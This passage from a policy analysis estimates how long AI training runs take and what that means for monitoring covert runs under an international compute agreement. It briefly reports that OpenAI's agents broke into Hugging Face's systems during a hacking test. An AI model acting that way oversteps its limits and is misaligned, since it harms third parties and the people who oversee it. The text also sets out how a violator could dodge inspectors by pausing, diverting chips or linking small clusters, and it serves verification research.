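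An operator in a hurry can lower this floor by choosing shorter tasks or cutting off long attempts. Khatri and colleagues interrupted answers that ran too long, and usually limited reasoning to 12,288 tokens to speed up their experiments. But a model that never finishes a long task in training may not learn to do one. If the forbidden capability is working alone for hours, for example to carry out a complicated cyberattack, a violator would have more trouble avoiding long attempts.

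Larger batches might also shorten a run. An operator with spare chips could base each update on more attempts and so may need fewer updates, though each extra attempt is likely to help less than the one before.

### Overlapping attempts and updates

Developers can lower the floor by letting attempts and updates overlap. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents post-training software, describes a setup in which one group of chips generates attempts while another updates the weights using whichever attempts have finished. A slow attempt keeps running and joins a later batch. The generating chips pause only to load new weights.

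However, a slow attempt may come from an outdated version of the model. If the weights have changed a lot since then, the attempt is a poor guide to how the current model should change. Developers therefore limit how old an attempt can be. The system in *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model, discards attempts more than one update old and waits if too few fresh ones are ready. Khatri and colleagues tried several limits and got the best results with a limit of eight updates.

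The age limit determines how far overlap can shorten the run. Without overlap, an hour-long attempt has to fit between two updates. With a limit of one update, one update can happen while the attempt is running, so updates can come every half hour. In the example above, this cuts the minimum length from 42 days to 21. With a limit of eight, nine updates fit into each hour and the minimum falls to less than five days. Shortening the run this way takes many more chips, because several batches of attempts have to run at once.

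These are ideal figures, and measured savings are smaller. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) compares the two approaches on machine-learning engineering, where the system has to execute the code the model writes. Across 40 matched updates, an update took an average of 97.0 minutes when the system waited for every attempt and 50.8 minutes with overlap. At those speeds, 1,000 updates would take 67 days without overlap and 35 days with it. *Frontis-MA1* also reports that the model practised each task about equally often, although overlap could in principle fill training with quick tasks and immediate failures.

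Olmo 3's developers also used overlap, but Morrison and colleagues found that the chips updating the weights still stood idle about 75% of the time, waiting for the model's attempts. These averaged over 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768, and adding more generating chips did not fully solve the problem. Ettinger and colleagues credit their software improvements with making RL four times as fast, so an authority that assumes a fixed minimum run length could find it out of date within a year or two.

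The results of Khatri and colleagues come from mathematics problems that take minutes at most, so their age limit of eight may not hold for tasks that last hours. Counting on the full 42 days in the example would be risky until someone publishes a test on tasks that long.

### Pausing and restarting

RL can be paused and resumed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI responded by halting research-cluster work in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. Many RL tasks consist of this kind of work.

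OpenAI disclosed on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its engineers had reviewed the halted workloads one at a time, letting some resume under new controls while others waited for changes. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued.

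OpenAI started or resumed the large run on 28 August, it reported four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of how it prepared a model called Astra for release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. The first announcement had called the large run "planned", but the second called it "previously paused", so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the hold.

OpenAI could hold back its largest run for weeks and keep training on a smaller scale, so a developer's RL evidently consists of separate runs that it can stop and start individually. This makes it easier for an authority to request a pause on suspicion, because a legitimate developer can comply without losing the work already done.

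The same flexibility helps a violator. An operator who expects an inspection can save a checkpoint, use the chips for permitted work and resume training when the inspectors have left. Pausing extends the run's wall-clock duration, giving the authority more days to notice it, but there is nothing to see while the run is idle. A covert run with ten days of training and two one-week breaks lasts 24 days but is visible on only ten.

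### Training without a clear end

A developer may also train almost continuously and release a checkpoint whenever it is good enough, which makes it harder to separate one run from the next. Olmo 3.1 was made in a similar way when its developers released an earlier model and then continued the same RL run for three weeks. Training had not reached a natural end at either release.

The final run is only a small part of the activity on a developer's chips. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took more than 91% of the chip-hours spent on RL. Most of the RL an inspector could observe at a developer like this would be experiments, and any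 of them might produce the model that matters.

A violator may need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which methods work. MiniMax's higher share of final training fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

If training has no end, the authority can't subtract its response time from the length of the run. It has to choose another event as the limit, and the most practical is probably when the total computation used on a model passes an agreed amount. Suppose the limit for post-training is 100,000 chip-hours, about what R1-Zero took. An operator training continuously would reach it in just over eight days with 512 chips, or about 42 days with 100.

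The chip-hour count has to follow the model's weights from one run to the next. Otherwise an operator could stop at 90,000 chip-hours, load the checkpoint into a new run and restart the count at zero. Whoever defines the count also has to decide how much experimental work to include, because experiments that produced no part of the final weights may still have taught the operator how to train them.

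Continuous training gives monitors more chances to detect it, because the chips stay busy after the operator passes the limit. But an alarm on day 30 would come three weeks after the operator with 512 chips had passed 100,000 chip-hours. It could still prevent the next 100,000, but the operator would already have checkpoints from the first 100,000.

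## Whether training runs will keep getting longer

A monitoring regime set up in 2026 may have to catch a run that starts in 2030. The largest published runs have become longer since 2020, and if that continued, an authority would have more time to detect a covert run. Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach an economic limit of about nine months, perhaps in 2027. The few very large runs since GPT-4 whose lengths are known suggest slower growth, and the forecast can't be checked against a 2026 flagship model because no training length for one is public.

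### The measured trend

In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, doubling roughly every two years. It assumed a constant growth rate and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date for the 38 top-five models described earlier. To estimate the uncertainty, it refitted the line to many random samples drawn from those models with repeats allowed. The middle 90% of the resulting growth factors ran from 1.3 to 1.5 a year.

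That interval reflects only chance variation within the sample, so the undisclosed runs could still change the trend.

The rate also depends on which models are included. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast of AI's electricity use by the American power-research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, puts growth in run length at 26% a year for notable models since 2010 and about 50% a year since 2018 for models in the top ten by computation. In the Harvard student's 2023 study of 95 runs, average length had no relationship with the year. Only the length of each year's longest run increased, and the student warns that this could be an artefact of having more data for later years.

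Longer training is one of three ways to put more computation into a model, along with more chips and faster chips. Among top-ten models since 2018, Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.53 times a year, the number of chips 1.69 times and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. These factors multiply, so Epoch AI compares their logarithms:

share due to longer runs = ln 1.53 ÷ (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 33%

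More recent rates attribute a smaller share of the growth in training computation to longer runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. If training time grew 1.4 times a year, it accounts for 21% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If runs stopped getting longer, computation would grow about 3.6 times a year, unless developers added chips faster.

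### Why there may be a ceiling

The economic argument for a limit starts with a developer who must finish a model by a fixed date, T, and has a fixed budget for chips. Starting later leaves less time to train, but the developer can buy better chips and use better algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S gets an amount of useful training per dollar proportional to

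F(S) = (T − S) × e^(gS)

The slope of this function is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1]. It reaches zero, and F its maximum, when

T − S = 1 ÷ g

A developer who trains for longer than 1 ÷ g has started too early, because a rival with the same budget could start later, finish on the same day and have a better model.

For algorithms, Epoch AI assumes progress of 3 times a year, meaning that a developer needs a third as much computation each year to reach the same performance. It assumes that the performance a dollar buys in chips grows 1.35 times a year. As continuous rates, these are natural logarithms, which add up:

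g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 per year

1 ÷ g = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, which is wide mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Epoch AI puts that rate at a factor of 2 to 6 per year, but other estimates fall outside this range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of AI models on a common scale, finds faster progress than earlier work but describes the results as broadly consistent. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and makes clear that these numbers are rough.

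The lowest and highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. It therefore measures how quickly followers can catch up with the frontier.

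Epoch AI's newer estimate of growth in chip performance per dollar is also higher, at 49% a year since 2023. The table shows the ceiling, 1 ÷ g, for each combination.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Source of the rate | Ceiling if chips improve 1.35 times a year | Ceiling if chips improve 1.49 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach, data and size fixed | 15.6 months | 13.8 months |
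| 2 times | Epoch AI, low end | 12.1 months | 11.0 months |
| 3 times | Epoch AI, central | 8.6 months | 8.0 months |
| 6 times | Epoch AI, high end | 5.7 months | 5.5 months |
| 10 times | Ho, best guess | 4.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, catch-up | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

Gundlach's rate is probably too low for this purpose, because a developer who waits also gets better training data, and Ho thinks better data may account for most of the measured progress. Ho's figure may be too high, because some innovations save more computation in larger runs, so part of the measured progress came from building bigger models. A developer with a fixed budget doesn't get that part by waiting. A rate of 3 to 10 times a year seems most defensible for a leading developer, which puts the ceiling at about four and a half to nine months.

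Epoch AI estimated when training runs will reach the ceiling by pairing random draws from its results for the trend and for the ceiling, and calculating when each pair met. The central estimate is May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The interval begins one month after the estimate came out, so the data could not rule out that run lengths were about to stop growing. Changing only the assumed rate of algorithmic progress moves the date to early 2026 if progress is 6x a year, and to mid-2025 if it is 10x a year.

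The ceiling is also a gentle one. Compared with a run of the best length, a run of length L gets

gL × e^(1 − gL)

as much useful training per dollar. At half the best length, this comes to 82%. A 100-day run gets 71% of what an 8.6-month run would. Developers with other reasons to prefer short runs, such as learning from the result sooner, therefore give up fairly little.

### How developers actually choose

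Epoch AI published the first version of this calculation in 2022, and the Harvard student tested it a year later. By then it had given several maximum run lengths, depending on which improvements a developer might wait for: 42.6 months for better chips alone, just under ten months for better chips and algorithms, 9.12 months for better chips and a growing budget, and 5.4 months for all three.

The student's study started with 746 training runs and kept 95, because most of the records didn't include a duration. The longest of the 95, from 2019, took 180 days (4,320 hours). That run ruled out the 5.4-month ceiling but was consistent with the other ceilings.

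The study found that developers mostly had not behaved as the calculation assumes. The average run used a chip design that was 2.54 years old, which gave about half the performance per dollar of the best chips available. If developers had been delaying their runs to get better hardware, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter ones from the same year. That pattern appeared only in 2016, for which the data included four runs. Members of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, told the student that progress in hardware and software was too hard to predict for anyone to plan a run around it.

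One of the study's tests is weaker than it looks. Longer runs got much more computation per dollar, which suggests that developers could have gained by training for even longer. But the study counted the full purchase price of the chips against each run, however briefly the run used them. This makes longer runs almost certain to look cheaper per unit of computation, and the study acknowledges that the result is unsurprising. It repeated the analysis for large runs, but defined those as anything above 10^20 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3,000 times that amount, so the repeated analysis still includes many projects that had little in common with those of a frontier company.

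The student ended up more than 95% confident that the calculation does not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that it would not in future. The surviving ceilings are still plausible, according to the study. A developer in a hurry would train for less time than the calculated length, so the calculation can give a reasonable upper limit even if it doesn't reflect developers' motives.

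An Epoch AI researcher later defended a limit of about a year on much the same grounds, in a reply now at the top of the study. The researcher grants that developers mainly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expects the limit to roughly hold as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

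Epoch AI's 2025 version also no longer treats growing budgets as a reason to delay a run. Epoch AI argues that, with some engineering effort, a developer can start at once and add newly bought chips during the run, much as Arcee did with Trinity Mini. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, and including budget growth of that size would cut the ceiling from 8.6 months to 4.5.

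The calculation also assumes smooth progress, but chips improve in jumps. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as developers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the ceiling on run length would be 10.4 months in the slow period and 6.7 months in the fast one. Epoch AI doubts that accounting for these jumps would substantially change its conclusions. For a particular run, though, the date of the next chip release could matter more than the average rate of progress.

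### Forecasts and the runs since

On a trend line that grows by a factor of 1.4 each year and reaches the crossing in May 2027, training runs last about 140 days in mid-2025 and a little over seven months in late 2026.

Only one very large run from the start of that period has a usable estimate of its length. EPRI suggests that xAI may have trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, for around 120 days. It infers this from when the company's Memphis cluster came online, in early September, and when pretraining ended, in early January. If training started after the cluster came online, the run was shorter. A run of 120 days would fall almost exactly on the trend line.

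Comparing Grok-3 with GPT-4 supports the trend less. EPRI puts Grok-3's computation at about 20 times that of GPT-4, which reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days and came out nearly two years earlier. Over that time, training length grew by about a quarter, or 13% a year, and accounted for only 8% of the growth in computation on Epoch AI's logarithmic measure. Larger and faster clusters accounted for nearly all the rest. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, especially because one length comes from a leak and the other from an inference, but they fit slow growth better than growth of 1.4 times a year.

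The longest known run has not become much longer either. EPRI lists Falcon-180B's 180-day run as the longest disclosed among recent large models. The longest run in the Harvard student's data, from 2019, also took 180 days. Salamandra's largest model was due to train for longer, but at a much smaller scale.

Almost no published data on 2026 runs can be compared with the forecast. Trinity Large, the largest 2026 run of known length, was far from being one of the five largest models. Epoch AI's dashboard lists growth rates for training computation, costs and chips but not for training time, so the July 2025 figure appears to be Epoch's latest.

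Soon after that estimate, Epoch AI itself predicted a slowdown. It and EPRI forecast that run lengths would grow by only 10–20% a year until 2030, because fast innovation makes developers want short development cycles. Epoch AI's draft analysis *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that run lengths will keep growing until they reach a full year, though it notes that competition may stop the growth sooner.

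| Forecast | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard student's study, 2023 | The longest run of each year keeps growing as before | 198 days in 2030 |
| Epoch AI's reply to it | 30% a year, starting from 90 days | Nine months by 2030 |
| Epoch AI, July 2025 | 1.4 times a year until the ceiling | 8.6 months in May 2027 |
| EPRI, August 2025 | 15% a year | 200 days by 2030 |
| Epoch AI's draft | Past trend continues up to one year | One year in about 2029 |

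The two forecasts of about 200 days agree partly by luck, since the student extrapolated a noisy series and recommended "a generous sprinkling of salt". Still, EPRI's slower growth looks more likely than the original trend because it fits the runs since GPT-4 and allows for competitive pressure.

### What could make runs shorter

Clusters have grown much larger. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could repeat Grok-3's training in about eight days. But so far, developers have mostly used bigger clusters to train bigger models.

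If training computation kept growing at its past rate, runs would have to get longer, because clusters have recently grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. AI chips also do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so the computing power of the largest site grows roughly 3.2 times a year. If training computation grows 5 times a year, a run that fills the largest site must last about 1.5 times as long each year.

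Developers can avoid this by training across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI's draft finds that the computing power used for frontier training already grows about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips. For that computing power to grow faster, the leading runs would have to use an ever larger share of the stock. The alternatives are longer runs or slower growth in computation. A shortage of electricity also favours longer runs, because a smaller cluster running for more days draws less power at any one time.

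Frequent releases discourage longer runs, because a company that trains a model for nine months might finish with one that is already behind its competitors. EPRI counts eight notable releases in the year to February 2025. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for only about two weeks in spring 2025 before OpenAI's o3 took it.

Fast releases do not always require short pretraining. A developer can post-train one base model several times and release each version, as Anthropic seems to have done with its models since Claude Opus 4.7. The long pretraining run then happens only once, perhaps while the developer is still releasing versions of an earlier base model. An inspector therefore cannot reliably infer how long the chips were training from the gap between two product launches.

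Greater use of post-training could shorten pretraining considerably, given the tenfold saving in computation that Epoch AI estimated. But a developer may use the saved computation to train a more capable model, and RL on long tasks can only be sped up so much. Total training time could stay the same, with RL taking up a larger share of it.

### What longer or shorter runs would mean for a monitoring regime

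If a response takes 20 days, as in the earlier example, an alarm would have to come by about day 242 of an 8.6-month run, day 180 of a 200-day run, or day 80 of a 100-day run. If runs lengthened to nine months, even an inspector who visited every quarter would come at least twice before the run ended.

An authority that counted on runs getting longer would be taking a risk. If it planned for alarms on day 242 and the run lasted 100 days, the first alarm could arrive more than four months after the operator had a finished model. Planning for 100 days when runs last nine months costs money and may cause more false alarms, but the authority can still stop the run. This is a good reason to plan for short runs even if longer ones seem somewhat more likely.

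The length of the largest run is also misleading for a rule with a fixed FLOP threshold, because developers have lengthened their biggest runs while making runs of any given size much faster. According to Epoch AI's figures, growth in the number and speed of chips multiplied the computing power behind a leading run by about 2.4 each year. A run that took 90 days on a leading cluster would take 38 days on one built a year later, and 16 days on one built the year after that. The run would then finish before a 20-day response was complete, even if it was detected on the first day.

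### Why a covert run may not follow the trend

Epoch AI's trend describes companies that compete to release the best model and can buy new chips. The operator of a covert run may not be competing, and may be unable to buy new chips. The ceiling on run length depends on developers gaining by waiting for better chips and algorithms, so it does not limit how long a covert run can last. Suppose an international agreement stopped algorithmic progress while chips kept improving by a factor of 1.35 a year. The ceiling would rise from 8.6 months to 40 months. If the agreement also kept the operator from buying new chips, waiting would gain it nothing and there would be no ceiling. An operator with a small hidden cluster might then train for years, provided it avoided detection.

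An operator with access to many chips has an incentive to make training runs shorter instead. The student's study notes that the economic calculation ignores what chips can do before and after a run. If a developer could rent any number of chips for any period, its cheapest plan would be to wait until the last moment and train very briefly on a huge number of them. The study treats this as practically impossible, partly because training can use only so many chips at once. But a government or company that already owns a large lawful data centre could come closer to it than a customer renting chips, by diverting its chips for two or three weeks and then returning them to their declared work.

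Followers also have more reason than leaders to start late and finish quickly, because a follower who waits can reach the same capability with far less computation. At MIRI's catch-up rate of 60-fold a year, the ceiling on run length is only 2.7 months. That rate would probably fall if an agreement stopped the leaders from releasing models and methods for others to copy, so it applies most clearly to an operator who breaks a rule while lawful development continues elsewhere.

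These incentives conflict, and the commercial trend does not show which will be stronger. An estimate of a covert run's length has to start from the chips its operator could gather and the computation the forbidden model would need.

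## Estimating how long a covert run would take

At an efficiency typical of large commercial clusters, 20,000 H100s would take about five months to complete a covert pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 would take about one month. The larger cluster could finish a post-training run of a tenth that size in three days. An authority can estimate these durations if it knows roughly how much computation the forbidden model needs, how many chips the operator has and how efficiently it uses them. The estimates are least reliable for very large clusters, where adding chips shortens a run by less than this calculation predicts.

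### Testing the formula

The calculation uses the formula from the start:

duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation)

A chip's peak speed is higher when it stores numbers less precisely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. At the 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 3.42 × 10^19 useful operations a day.

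Llama 3.1 405B needed about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and ran on 16,384 H100s, so the formula gives

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ (16,384 × 3.42 × 10^19) = 64 days

The chip-hours on record point to 78–87 days, so the estimate is 14 to 23 days too short. Stoppages explain eight or nine of those days, since Meta reported that just over 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. The other 6 to 14 days may be due to the chips averaging less than 40% of their peak speed even while they were working, or to uncertainties in the chip-hour record.

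The formula also gives too short a time for DeepSeek-V3, predicting 47 days on its 2,048 chips, while the developer's chip-hours imply 54. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama are too short because developers usually quote utilisation for periods when training is running normally. The formula requires an average over the whole calendar period, including repairs and restarts, which was 30–33% for Llama.

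An authority planning for a covert run should still use 40% or more, because an estimate that is slightly too short leaves time to spare. Scher and colleagues use 50% with 8-bit numbers, which they call "realistic but optimistic".

### Three reference runs

The table applies the formula to H100s working with 16-bit numbers. The last three rows show the same post-training run at lower utilisation.

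| Run | H100s | Utilisation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 10^26 FLOP | 20,000 | 40% | 146 |
| Pretraining, 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 40% | 29 |
| Post-training, 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 | 40% | 3 |
| Post-training, 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 | 20% | 6 |
| Post-training, 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 | 10% | 12 |
| Post-training, 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 | 5% | 23 |

At the utilisation Meta averaged for Llama, the pretraining runs would take 178–198 days on the smaller cluster and 36–40 on the larger one. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, they would take 73 and 15 days. An operator may save less time than this, because parts of the training usually need more precise numbers.

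The three-day figure for post-training is unrealistic if the run consists mainly of RL. Post-training would then take 6 to 23 days at the 5–20% utilisation in Denain and Wu's main analysis, and nearly four months at 1%, their lowest figure.

An RL run also has a minimum length, however many chips the operator has. To fit 1,000 updates into three days, each update would have to finish in about four minutes. That may be possible for short mathematics problems, but at the pace measured in *Frontis-MA1*, 1,000 updates would take 35 days even with overlap. An authority should calculate both durations and use the longer one, provided it knows roughly what kind of tasks the run uses.

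The inputs for a real covert run would be much less certain than those in the table. Suppose the authority estimates from intelligence that a site holds between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s and that the operator's utilisation is between 30% and 50%. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take between 58 and 390 days. The authority has to plan for 58 days, or 29 if the operator might use 8-bit numbers.

### Fewer chips or fewer days

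A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days at 40% utilisation, regardless of how many chips the operator uses. Using fewer chips makes the site easier to hide but lengthens the run, which leaves more time to detect it. The table lists how long clusters of different sizes would need, alongside Scher and colleagues' rough judgements of how hard each would be to find.

| H100s | Difficulty of finding the cluster | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
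|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 292 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 292 days | 80 years |

An operator needs at least 8,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, which is close to the cluster size that intelligence services could probably locate. Reaching 10^24 FLOP within a month takes only about 1,000 H100s. A lower limit on computation therefore also forbids runs that are quicker and easier to hide.

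Whether more chips or more days is the safer choice for the operator depends on how the daily chance of discovery rises with the size of the site. Suppose the chance is 0.5% a day for 20,000 chips and five times as high, 2.5%, for 100,000. Over the full run, the operator's risk is then the same with either cluster:

20,000 chips: 1 − 0.995^146 = 52%

100,000 chips: 1 − 0.975^29 = 52%

If the authority needs 20 days to respond, however, the alarm must come within the first 126 days of the run on the smaller cluster and the first nine days on the larger one. The chance of a timely alarm falls to 47% for the smaller cluster and 20% for the larger. A slow response therefore gives the operator a reason to prefer a short run on many chips, even if the larger site is easier to notice.

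These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the time before training starts. A secret site for 100,000 chips takes time to build and equip, and the authority might discover it meanwhile. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could locate large data centres within days or weeks. The short run is therefore practical mainly for an operator who can divert chips from a lawful data centre.

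### Why extra chips stop helping

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the largest training run could soon use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if current trends hold. The formula gives 28 hours for 10^26 FLOP on a cluster of that size. A real run would probably take much longer, because utilisation falls as a run of fixed size is spread over more chips.

One reason is the size of the batch. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time. This makes each adjustment to the weights more accurate, so the run needs fewer steps, but the benefit shrinks as batches grow. A common approximation is

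number of steps = minimum number × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, which depends on the model and its data, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps. If the operator then doubles both the batch and the number of chips, each step takes as long as before, but the number of steps falls by only a quarter. A 60-day run would shrink to 45 days and use 50% more computation. Doubling both again would bring it to about 38 days. Larger batches alone could not shorten it below 30 days.

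An operator can instead keep the batch the same and divide each step among more chips, but the chips have to exchange results before the next step. Suppose a step takes five seconds, four for calculation and one for communication. With four times as many chips, the calculation could take one second. If communication still takes a second, the step takes two seconds, so the run becomes 2.5 times as fast instead of four times, and its utilisation falls from 40% to 25%. In this example, adding chips could make the run at most five times as fast.

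Developers reduce communication delays by having chips continue calculating while they exchange results. However, a larger cluster has more chips that must exchange results, and the delays grow if the operator spreads the chips over several sites to hide them.

Larger clusters also fail more often. The Llama 3 cluster failed every 2.7 hours on average. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every 27 minutes. If each failure took away 16 minutes of training, the Llama 3 cluster would still train 90% of the time, but the larger cluster would train only about 40% of the time. A run that needed 29 days of uninterrupted training would then take about 73 days on the larger cluster.

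That is probably too pessimistic. The Llama 3 cluster had 16 times as many chips as the 1,024-chip job described earlier, but failed only about three times as often. Operators can also keep spare machines ready and save checkpoints more frequently. Good engineering can reduce failures more than it can reduce the other two limits.

The published record doesn't show how short a run of 10^26 FLOP could be. The shortest documented run above 10^24 FLOP took 33 days, but its developer had only 2,048 chips. For a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 H100s, 29 days is a reasonable planning figure, since Meta kept a cluster a sixth of that size working at a useful rate. With a million or more H100s, the run would probably take much longer than the formula's result, which is a lower bound.

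### Better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the total FLOP in the formula. Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 146 days to train on 20,000 H100s would take about 49 days on the same chips a year later, and about 16 days the year after that.

Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Another improvement of that size would cut the 146-day run to 20 days, possibly with little warning for the authority.

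If an agreement fixes its limit at 10^26 FLOP, a year later an operator can lawfully use a third of that computation to train a model as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent. Cutting the limit to a third each year would keep the same capability forbidden, but the forbidden runs would become shorter and fit on smaller clusters.

A covert operator benefits from better algorithms only if it learns about them. It could read published research, steal methods from other developers, or run its own experiments, though the experiments would take chips away from the main run. An agreement that restricts research could therefore make covert runs longer, even if no hidden chips were found.

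### What a limit on cluster size does

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits both training computation and unmonitored hardware. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts all further training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from inspectors.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it. Smaller clusters can stay outside these facilities, though the bans on large runs still apply to them. Their owners are not allowed to network them into a larger system or move chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own a cluster above the limit.

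The cluster limit sets a minimum duration for a forbidden run on unmonitored chips:

minimum duration = FLOP limit ÷ (speed of the largest unmonitored cluster × highest plausible utilisation)

| Limit in the draft | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required above 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 days |
| Post-training banned above 10^23 FLOP | 183 days | 73 days |
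| Training banned above 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |

Using the 8-bit assumptions, Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the main ban. Since the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full towards the limits, an authority should plan for two years rather than five. Two years is still far longer than any published run.

The cluster limit does much less to protect the ban on post-training. An operator with a downloaded model and 16 H100s could exceed the post-training limit in 73 days. An RL run would take about two years if low utilisation held it to 10% of the 16-bit speed, but fine-tuning on fixed examples is less affected because it doesn't have to wait for the model's attempts. Scher and colleagues mention that the cluster limit might have to drop to eight H100-equivalents, which would double every duration in the table.

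An operator might also break the cluster limit by linking many small clusters. At 40% utilisation, a hundred clusters would cut the five years to 18 days if they worked together perfectly. The draft treats clusters as one if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, which Scher and colleagues consider faster than internet connections outside data centres. At that speed, transferring a model with 90 billion 16-bit weights takes about a minute.

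Training such a model on 1.8 trillion tokens would take about 10^24 FLOP. With four million tokens per batch, the run has 450,000 steps, and a one-minute exchange between clusters after every step would add about ten months. The operator could cut the delay to about three days by letting each cluster train alone for 100 steps between exchanges, but the model might learn less well. Slow connections therefore make it harder, but not impossible, to finish a run in less than the minimum duration.

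The agreement would also be vulnerable at the start, because countries would have 120 days to move their chips into declared facilities. In that time, 244 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10^24 FLOP. These chips would cost less than $8 million at the 2025 price.

Better algorithms weaken the cluster limit too. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then in two years 16 H100s would need only 203 days to reach a capability that takes them five years today. To give the same protection, the draft's limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and give this as a reason to restrict research as well as hardware.

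With progress that fast, an operator facing a five-year run would do better to wait. If it starts after S years, it finishes after

S + 5 × 3^(−S) years

The total time, including the wait, is shortest when S is about 1.55. The operator would then wait 19 months, train for 11 and finish after about two and a half years, half the time it would take if it started at once. The chips would also be exposed for only those 11 months.

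The minimum duration does not apply to monitored chips. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. The draft allows such sites to keep operating existing models, so inspectors would have to recognise forbidden training within hours or rely on technical restrictions that prevent it.

### The covert project in Plan A

In its scenario *AI 2040*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects a much larger covert effort. The group recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China would move their AI chips into data centres that both can audit, and would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A would let AI continue to advance under supervision.

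AI Futures Project's *Plan A* accepts that some chips would stay hidden. A supplement to the plan considers a well-run Chinese diversion project that begins a year before the deal. It estimates that the project could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader of the supplement reports a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but according to a reply, that figure does not yet account for the chance of detection.

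In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That share, 0.25%, is towards the low end of the interval. Still, 500,000 H100-equivalents is about half the 1.02 million that Epoch AI lists for OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, one of the largest data centres in the world today.

At 40% utilisation, the formula gives these durations:

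| Run | 500,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training, 10^25 FLOP | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| Pretraining, 10^26 FLOP | 6 days | 2 days |
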